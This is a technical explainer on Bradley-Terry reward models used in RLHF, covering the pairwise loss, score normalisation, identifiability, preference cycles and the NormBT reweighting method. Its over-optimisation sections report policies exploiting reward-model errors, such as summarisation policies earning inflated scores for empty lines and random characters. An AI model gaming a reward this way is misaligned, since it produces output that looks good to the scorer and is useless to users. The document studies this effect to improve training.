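# Bradley-Terry reward models: the pairwise loss, score normalisation, and checks before policy optimisation

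## What a reward model is and how a policy is trained against it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the score r(x, y). Developers use it in place of human judgement when training language models, because many of the qualities they want in a response, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone, have no formula, and people cannot grade the millions of responses that a training run produces. Instead, people compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they preferred. A language model, the policy, then learns to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores.

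Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published that assumption in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s, and Elo chess ratings use the same idea. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it to deep reinforcement learning. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and a network fitted to their choices supplied the reward. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to text with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, though its labellers picked the best of four responses rather than the better of two. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used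 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Its labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method to general instructions to produce InstructGPT.

### One comparison, followed through training

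Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check recent sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The prompt x, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l form a preference pair (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). The pair doesn't record why the person chose that answer. They may have preferred it for the correct name, the full sentences or the advice to check, and only the other pairs in the dataset can help distinguish these explanations.

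Developers ask labellers to compare responses because people are poor at giving absolute grades. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 training prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and so more data from each reading. Their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second labeller would have reversed the label for roughly one pair in four.

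During training, the network scores the two responses separately. Suppose it starts by giving the rejected Zuma answer 0.2 and the chosen Ramaphosa answer −0.1. The loss is large when the rejected response outscores the chosen one, so the update raises the Ramaphosa score and lowers the Zuma score. If training ends with the Ramaphosa answer at 1.3 and the Zuma answer at −0.7, the score gap, Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), is 2.0.

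The developer now freezes the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting labels while the policy trained. They restarted the reward model's training 19 times in a run, each time using all the labels collected so far. They needed this for their best results on summarisation, but a bug in any part broke the whole run, and they often discovered bad labelling only after training had finished. They recommended working in batches instead: collecting comparisons, training the reward model, holding it fixed while the policy trains, then collecting new comparisons from the new policy. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from policies already trained on scores. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the kind of text the policy produced before it was trained against that reward model.

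The last stage involves no human labelling. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the frozen reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with human labels. Ziegler and colleagues trained reward models for their style tasks on as few as 5,000 human choices, then ran the policy for 2 million episodes, or 400 scored responses per human choice. A policy asked about the South African president may write a bare name or a page on the history of the office, and because no labeller has seen either response, the score is an extrapolation. When the reward model scores a response too high, policy training makes such responses more frequent. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), for example, early policies received inflated rewards for empty lines and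 random characters.

### The network that produces the score

Nearly all of a reward model is an ordinary language model. Such a model turns the text at each position into a long vector, the hidden state, and an output layer converts that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, from which the probabilities of the next token follow. To make a reward model, the developer removes the output layer and attaches a linear head, which is a single list of weights as long as the hidden state. The score is the weighted sum:

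r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the hidden state and η is the list of weights. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the head adds only about four thousand weights.

The head normally takes the hidden state at the last token as input. In these models, each hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so only the last one depends on the entire prompt and response. Liu and colleagues mention pooling over several positions as another option. The head outputs one score for the whole response. Stiennon and colleagues gave their policy no reward at intermediate tokens, so the policy-training algorithm has to estimate which parts of a summary contributed to the score.

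Ziegler and colleagues explained that they started from a language model because judging text requires processing language well. Stiennon and colleagues started from the model they had already fine-tuned on written summaries and initialised the new head randomly. Training usually adjusts every weight, not just those in the head. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The reward model can differ in size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save compute and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

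### What the policy maximises

A policy that simply maximised its expected score would drift to wherever the reward model errs most generously. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from a reference policy π_ref, typically the supervised model from which policy training starts:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

The first average is over prompts and the policy π's responses to them, and the second is over prompts. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises distance from the reference policy.

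The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each response the policy writes has a probability under the policy and a probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in one of their style tasks. At that distance, a typical response is about 400 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy.

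In code, the penalty is subtracted from each score, so the policy trains on r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted it token by token, which gives the same total because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task itself, since labellers judged style and the penalty kept the text coherent.

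The objective has an exact solution for each prompt:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for a single prompt is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

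The best policy reweights each of the reference policy's responses by exp(score/β). Suppose the reference policy gives only the two South African answers, Zuma with probability 0.6 and Ramaphosa with probability 0.4. With the scores above and β = 1, the odds in favour of Ramaphosa rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and his probability goes from 0.40 to 0.83. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁴ and the probability is 0.97. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing because it cancels in Z(x). Doubling both scores has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its score.

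Real coefficients are often much smaller than 1. On news summaries Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. At the exact optimum, one standard deviation of score would then multiply a response's odds by about 22,000. Actual training stops short of this. In a test task with a known reward function the same researchers found their policies well below the optimum after 2 million episodes, with most of the gap closing after longer training. The formula is best read as the direction in which training pushes, and as a warning about how hard it pushes when β is small. (Notation varies here. Liu and colleagues write τ for this coefficient, and Aouad and colleagues use β for its inverse.)

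Several algorithms move the policy towards this optimum, and they differ in what they compare each score with. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network to predict the expected reward, makes responses that score above the prediction more probable, and applies a clipping rule to limit how far one update can move the policy. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also draws several responses per prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores.

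### Best-of-n, proxy reward and gold reward

A reward model can also steer output without any policy training. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from a fixed policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy. This gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value tested. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. The method takes a lot of compute for large n but is convenient for research, because the experimenter can set the amount of optimisation exactly and there is no training run that could fail.

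Any study of such optimisation needs two measures of quality. The proxy reward is the score that the policy or the best-of-n procedure maximises. The gold reward is a more trusted measure, kept outside the optimisation and used to check the proxy. Fresh human judgements would be the natural gold reward, but they cost too much to collect at every point along a curve. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then used it again to score the optimised outputs. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward to label up to 300,000 pairs drawn from 1,000 prompts.

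This arrangement lets researchers see when over-optimisation begins, after which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. It also simplifies the problem. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels had none of the inconsistency of human labellers. Aouad and colleagues added runs with random labelling noise that reversed about a third of the labels, but such noise does not reproduce systematic human mistakes. The arrangement also cannot reveal a fault that the gold model shares with its proxies, such as a bias towards long answers.

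### Scalar scores beside other rewards

Sources of reward other than learned scores are now common. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with unit tests, software can check the result directly. For other tasks, a language model can judge the response in words against written criteria, and the developer extracts a grade or a preference from that judgement. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π* to express the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

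Scalar reward models remain useful when quality has no checkable answer and there are many responses to score, since each score takes only one pass through the network. For a coding model, unit tests can establish that a program works, while a reward model can score readability and style of explanation, which are matters of preference. Developers also use the scores outside policy training, to filter data or to pick the best of several generated examples. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still present the learned reward model as the core of the standard pipeline, with AI feedback and verifiable rewards as extensions of it. They also call PPO-based RLHF an important baseline in open-source work, but the open-source system they name for this is LLaMA 2, from 2023. Their account is therefore better evidence that the method remains a reference point than that it leads current practice.

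## The pairwise logistic loss and what it determines

Preference pairs record choices, while a reward model has to output scores. The Bradley-Terry assumption connects the two by stating how probable each choice is, given the scores:

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(Δ)

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to". The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, y_w)) gives the second form, which depends only on the score gap Δ.

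This curve follows from a simple model of how a labeller chooses. The labeller's impression of each response is its score plus a random error, and the labeller picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve with a long right tail), the probability of picking y_w is exactly σ(Δ). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses this fact to place the Bradley-Terry model within a wider family, in which each response has a distribution of quality. The model of the labeller relies on two strong assumptions: a response has the same score whatever it is compared with, and the errors have the same spread in every comparison.

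### From the assumption to the loss

The likelihood of a dataset is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices together. For n independent comparisons it is the product of the n values σ(Δ). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximisation into minimisation:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(Δ_i)

Each pair contributes −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)) to the loss. The derivative of this term with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). Its magnitude, 1 − σ(Δ), determines how strongly the pair affects the scores and equals the probability that the model gave to the response the labeller rejected.

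| Score gap Δ | Probability of the observed choice | Loss | Gradient weight 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

The loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength. This push is about six times as strong for a pair scored in the wrong order by one unit as for a pair scored in the right order by two. The South African pair began at Δ = −0.3, where the loss is 0.854 and the weight is 0.574, and ended at Δ = 2, shown in the first row of the table.

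With the linear head described earlier, the score gap is η · [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)]. Liu and colleagues point out that estimating η with fixed hidden states is therefore a logistic regression on feature differences. The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability p into 1 − p. An intercept would represent a preference for whichever response the labeller saw first, and a pair stored only as "chosen" and "rejected" does not record the display order.

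### Rankings split into pairs

A labeller who ranks K responses makes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The developer lists every pair in the ranking, marks the higher-ranked response as chosen, and applies the same loss to each pair. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs.

These pairs are not independent, since a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. The InstructGPT researchers first shuffled all pairs into one dataset, and their reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response could contribute to K − 1 separate updates, which resembled training on the same data several times. They then made all the pairs from one prompt a single batch element and averaged their loss. This stopped the overfitting and improved validation accuracy and loss. It also reduced computation, because the network scored each response once and reused the score in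 every pair. Averaging also gives a prompt with nine ranked responses the same weight as a prompt with four.

### The free shift and the fixed unit

Adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), leaves the loss unchanged. Both scores in a pair belong to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels in the gap between them. The two South African answers could score 1.3 and −0.7, or 6.3 and 4.3, and the loss would be 0.127 either way. The value of c(x) can differ for every prompt, and only the network's initialisation and architecture determine which c(x) training produces.

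More data of the same kind cannot remove this freedom. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that when items fall into groups with no comparisons between them, no amount of data can rank an item in one group against an item in another. Preference datasets have this structure by design, with each prompt as its own group. A response that scores 6 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* criticises Bradley-Terry scores because this makes it hard to set a threshold above which a response counts as acceptable. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, use the scores of their trained policies only to compare methods, since a score of zero has no calibrated meaning. The exact optimum of the policy objective does not depend on c(x), but c(x)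 can change which responses a developer keeps when filtering data from many prompts with one cut-off. Normalising the scores with one fixed mean does not prevent this, because it removes only a shift that all prompts share.

However, the loss does fix the unit of the scores. Solving p = σ(Δ) for the gap gives Δ = log[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds. A gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 means 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Doubling every score would turn that 88% into 98% and change the loss. If three in four labellers prefer one response, the expected loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.1, because any larger gap raises the loss on the dissenting labels by more than it lowers the loss on the others.

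Log-odds measure how consistently people choose, which is not the same as how much better a response is. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds as the difference in quality that a labeller would find after careful thought, multiplied by the attention the labeller gives to that comparison. If attention is the same everywhere, the fit recovers quality up to a common factor, and low attention only shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. Xing illustrates how much people differ with a perceptual experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars lay closer to a target angle. One step of objective difference moved one participant's log-odds by 0.45 and another's by 2.70. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Judging angles is very different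 from judging essays, but in both cases choices establish the size of a gap only through their frequencies. Where a pair has a single label, the reward model must infer the size from similar pairs.

### When no finite best fit exists

For a single pair with a single label, the loss log(1 + exp(−Δ)) falls as the score gap Δ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimises it. Likewise, if an item wins all its comparisons, raising its score always lowers the loss.

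Once a rule such as "the scores sum to zero" removes the free shift, a fixed set of items has a unique finite fit if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Equivalently, however one divides the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Lester Ford found this condition in 1957 (Bong and Rinaldo also credit Zermelo's 1929 paper). *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it as the requirement that a graph with an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten be strongly connected.

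Suppose A beats B three times and C three times, and B beats C in two of three comparisons. Neither B nor C beats A, so the condition fails for the groups {A} and {B, C}. The best fit has a gap of log 2 between B and C and an infinite score for A. If C then beats A once, the wins form a loop from A to B to C and back to A, and all three scores become finite.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, connect Ford's condition to separation in logistic regression. In complete separation, some assignment of scores puts every winner strictly above its loser, and all the fitted probabilities of the observed results go to 1. In quasi-complete separation, only some of these probabilities go to 1, as in the example before C's win. Their method traces the chains of wins to find which fitted probabilities are 0, 1 or undetermined, then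 fits the rest. They warn that an ordinary iterative fit will converge slowly or not at all when some scores are infinite.

Preference data for language models rarely come close to meeting Ford's condition. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives a simple case in which the condition holds, where the comparisons link all the items and each compared pair has at least one win in each direction. When one labeller ranks nine responses, the ranking gives 36 pairwise wins with no reversals, so the top response never loses and the bottom one never wins. If every response had its own free score, the best fit would require infinite gaps between scores on every such prompt.

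A reward model avoids infinite score gaps only to the extent that its responses share weights, so that widening the gap on one prompt changes the gaps on others. With fixed hidden states, no finite head weights η minimise the loss if some η scores at least one chosen response above its rejected response and none below. Such an η exists for a head with 4,096 weights and any 4,096 pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent. A network that also adjusts its hidden states can order many more pairs correctly, so its scores may keep growing as long as training continues.

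### What the fit recovers when the assumption is false

Nothing guarantees that real choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Let p be the true probability that y beats y′ on a given prompt, and let q = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) be the model's probability. The expected loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true choice, which does not depend on the scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that the expected loss over a whole dataset is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and modelled choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model that minimises this average divergence.

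The projection is exact when the true probabilities belong to the family. Pukdee and colleagues express this requirement in terms of the ratio between how often y appears as chosen with y′ as rejected and how often the reverse occurs. A score function exists if and only if some positive function h makes this ratio equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for every pair. This holds when the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other, given the prompt, from two distributions p₊ and p₋. In that case h = p₊/p₋, and the recovered score is log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]. A developer who takes good responses from one generator and bad ones from another meets this condition by construction.

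A dataset in which writers make each chosen response by editing the rejected one does not meet the independence condition. Pukdee and colleagues treat such editing as a warning sign, but it does not show that the Bradley-Terry formula fails, because independence is sufficient for the formula but not necessary. For example, if a policy generates two responses and a labeller who follows the formula picks one, the chosen and rejected responses generally depend on each other, yet the formula still holds exactly.

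Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items to show what happens when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. They used one set of choice probabilities that obeyed the Bradley-Terry formula and another that broke it but had the same projection. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the formula held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points where it did not. More labels bring the fit closer to the projection, but the projection may still be some distance from the true probabilities.

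The fit weights each pair by its frequency, so the scores also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever a Bradley-Terry model cannot capture the preferences perfectly, the best-fitting scores change with the distribution the responses were drawn from. Two developers with the same labellers and unlimited labels can therefore get different reward models if they compare different responses. For the same reason, the scores may not be the best fit for the responses of a policy that has moved away from the training data.

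Even when the assumption holds, the recovery guarantee covers only pairs like those in the data. Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of a connected comparison graph to neural networks. In their version, connectivity is low when two score functions can assign nearly the same gap to every training pair and still differ widely on the test responses. They trained separate linear heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using fixed hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested every head on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The head trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82.2% accuracy, and the one trained on SHP reached 78.4%. The heads trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, which concentrate on safety, reached 74.8% and 74.0%. The safety datasets had larger average gaps than SHP but much lower connectivity to the test responses. With only four datasets,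 however, it is difficult to separate the effect of connectivity from that of subject matter.

### A majority winner in second place

An example from Xing shows that the projection can get the order wrong. Responses A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, but labellers notice some differences more easily than others. B and C might be short answers that differ by one obvious mistake, while A is a longer answer whose merits take time to check. Xing gives the log-odds as ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small. In every pair, most labellers prefer the better response.

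With all three pairs equally common and C's score set to zero, let a and b be the scores of A and B. For small ε, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, and the conditions for the lowest loss reduce to two linear equations:

2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε

Their solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so the fit ranks B above A. Xing reports that the reversal persists at ε = 0.4. Solving the exact equations at that value gives scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, and these probabilities:

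| Comparison | True log-odds | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.728 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.752 |

A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, an average of 64%. At the best fit, each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number, so when every pair is equally common, the item with the higher average win rate gets the higher score. B's wide margin over C, a weak response, therefore puts it ahead of A. Voting theorists call a ranking by average win rate the Borda count, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites an earlier proof that the Bradley-Terry optimum ranks responses the same way.

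More labels in the same proportions would not help, since the calculation already uses the true probabilities, but changing the proportions would. If labellers compared A with B twice as often as they compared either with C, the exact fit at ε = 0.4 would give A 1.09 and B 1.00. A more flexible network would not help either. Xing proves that the choices alone are not enough to distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that labellers tend to overlook.

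Xing made up the numbers, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. The reversal can occur only if attention varies sharply between pairs of responses to the same prompt. If it did occur, best-of-n sampling would choose B over A every time.

### Cycles, mixed populations and the case for a single score

A set of scores can reproduce the true probabilities only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In Xing's example, the loop A to B to C to A sums to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores fit exactly even though the majorities agree on an order. A more familiar failure is the Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preferences themselves are circular. For example, three labellers with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B prefer A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that no scalar score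 can represent this cycle because if r(A) exceeds r(B) and r(B) exceeds r(C), then r(A) must exceed r(C). The Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

One person can have cyclic preferences too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons, for example accuracy in one pair and length in the next. Language models that supply preference labels also choose inconsistently. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that their choices come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, and fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, but acknowledges that such a complex model may not be identifiable from the data.

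How much cyclic preferences matter depends on how large the cyclic part is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the pool of annotators grows. However, a single cycle among many responses may barely worsen a scalar fit. Xing tested 15,001 human votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The votes were more cyclic than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008), which is evidence against an exact fit by any scalar score. But the best scalar fit lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. Counting ties as half a win each weakened the evidence for cycles to p = 0.06.

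This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for reward models, because the votes compare whole models over many prompts. Such averaging can hide strong cycles among the responses to a single prompt. It can also create cycles that no individual voter has.

Mixed populations of labellers cause problems even without cyclic preferences. If half firmly prefer short answers and half firmly prefer long ones, the best-fitting score gap is zero, the same as if every labeller were indifferent. With a 60–40 split the gap is 0.41, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by about 58. Two responses that started out equally probable would end at 98% and 2%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairwise choices alone cannot identify which types of labeller are present; that requires rankings of three or more responses.

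The main defence of the scalar score is practical, since the policy objective and the algorithms described earlier need one number for each response, and cyclic preferences leave no best response to optimise towards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends reading the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to the feedback process, without claiming that human values are literally scalar or logistic. That reading fits the projection result well, provided "local" means the distribution of responses that labellers actually compared.

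*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) goes further and argues that optimisation does not need accurate probabilities, only scores in the right order. This is correct for best-of-n, since any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the winner unchanged. But the right order is not enough for the KL-penalised objective, where the size of the gap between scores determines how far the policy moves. The argument also does not address Xing's example, in which the order itself is wrong.

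Some kinds of optimisation also work without a scalar score for each response. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes the General Preference Model, which scores a pair of responses jointly, with s(y, y′) = −s(y′, y), and can represent cycles. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy as a player in a two-player game, where a response earns reward by beating the opponent's. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the solution as a policy that no other policy can consistently beat. For the three-way cycle above, this policy gives each response a probability of one third, while equal Bradley-Terry scores would leave the reference policy unchanged. The drawback is that a response has a value only against particular opponents.

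Other researchers keep the scalar and change how they fit it. One of their goals is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow a single ranking if it agrees with every majority. Xing's example violates this rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can enforce it, much as doubling the A–B comparisons did above. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different fitting algorithm, which broke the rule less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model did on synthetic and real preferences, including data with Condorcet cycles. The algorithm applies to linear reward models, and extending it to non-linear ones remains an open question.

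## How the loss behaves when a language model is trained on it

A network approaches the best-fitting scores through many small updates. How much each pair contributes to an update depends only partly on how badly the network ranks that pair.

For the linear head, the chain rule turns the loss's derivative with respect to the gap into a gradient for the head's weights. The gradient and its length, or norm, are:

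∇_η L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)]

‖∇_η L‖ = (1 − σ(Δ)) × d

Here d is the distance between the final hidden states of the two responses. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) measures the error, but d can be large or small whether the ranking is right or wrong.

Suppose the network gives two pairs the same gap of −1, but the hidden states are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other. The error factor is 0.731 for both, so the head's gradient has length 7.31 for the distant pair and 0.73 for the close one. Even a distant pair ranked correctly with a gap of 2 contributes a gradient of length 1.19, more than the close pair that the network ranks wrongly. A step of size a along the head's gradient changes the pair's own gap by a(1 − σ(Δ))d², so for the two pairs with a gap of −1, the distant pair's gap changes 100 times as much as the close pair's.

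The error then passes through the head into the network. It pushes the chosen response's hidden state in the direction of η and the rejected one's in the opposite direction, and backpropagation carries both pushes to the same weights θ:

∇_θ L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) (J_w − J_l)ᵀ η

J_w and J_l are the Jacobians, which record how each entry of the two hidden states changes with each weight. If the responses are nearly identical, so are their Jacobians, and the two pushes almost cancel. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, assume that the difference between the Jacobians is at most a constant times d, which puts an upper limit on this part of the gradient. The limit guarantees weak gradients for close pairs, but gradients could also be weak for distant pairs, so they also measured how the gap's full gradient varies with d. The correlation was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter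 model from Google. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it was 0.68 at the start of training and later rose to 0.93.

### Reweighting close pairs

Some close pairs matter a great deal. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the task is to write a Go function that returns the largest prime factor of a non-prime number. The two answers differ by one letter. The correct one tests whether the candidate factor j is prime, while the other tests whether the input n is prime and so always returns 1. The reward model they trained with the plain loss ranked this pair wrongly.

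The example comes from RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Among its four categories, Reasoning had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Among pairs with nearly equal score gaps, the gradient still rose with distance, so differences in error do not explain the pattern.

Their remedy, NormBT, gives each pair a weight that falls with distance:

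L = −(1/n) Σ w_i log σ(Δ_i), with w_i = μ/(d_i + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero, and μ is a running average of the distance. After each batch, μ becomes 0.9μ plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. Training treats w_i as a constant, since otherwise the network could lower the loss just by moving hidden states apart. If μ is 5 in the example above, the weights are 0.5 and 5, and both pairs give the head a gradient of about 3.7. The distant pair's gap then moves ten times as far as the close pair's, compared with a hundred times as far without the weights.

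Xie and colleagues trained both networks for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of several public datasets, and on the curated Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset of the same size. They tuned the learning rate of the plain loss separately. The results are percentages of RewardBench pairs in the right order:

| Network and data | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
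|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The gains were mainly where the gradient analysis predicts them. Accuracy sometimes fell in other categories. For example, Llama's Chat accuracy on the Skywork data fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. A repeat on 40,000 pairs with five random seeds per method gave an average gain of 1.5 ± 0.6 points and a Reasoning gain of 5.2 ± 2.1. The running average was essential. Without it, Gemma's average on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8%, well below its average with the plain loss.

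The comparison also included label smoothing, layer normalisation, gradient clipping, two margin-based losses, and batch sum-to-zero regularisation, which restrains the size of the scores. NormBT had the highest average in each comparison. It also did best when the researchers used the Gemma reward models to choose among up to 402 responses and scored the choices with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The researchers did not train a policy against any of the reward models.

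Every logistic regression has the distance effect that Xie and colleagues call a bias, because a change in the weights alters the score gap more for a distant pair. NormBT gives close pairs more weight, as if the developer had collected them more often, so a pair at half the average distance counts twice. With enough data, this changes the best fit only if the network's scores cannot match the true preferences exactly, in which case the fit favours close pairs. The extra weight helps when close pairs contain subtle but real errors, but it amplifies noise when they are near-duplicates with arbitrary labels, a risk that Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Their own datasets were curated or annotated by people, and they had removed pairs with identical ratings.

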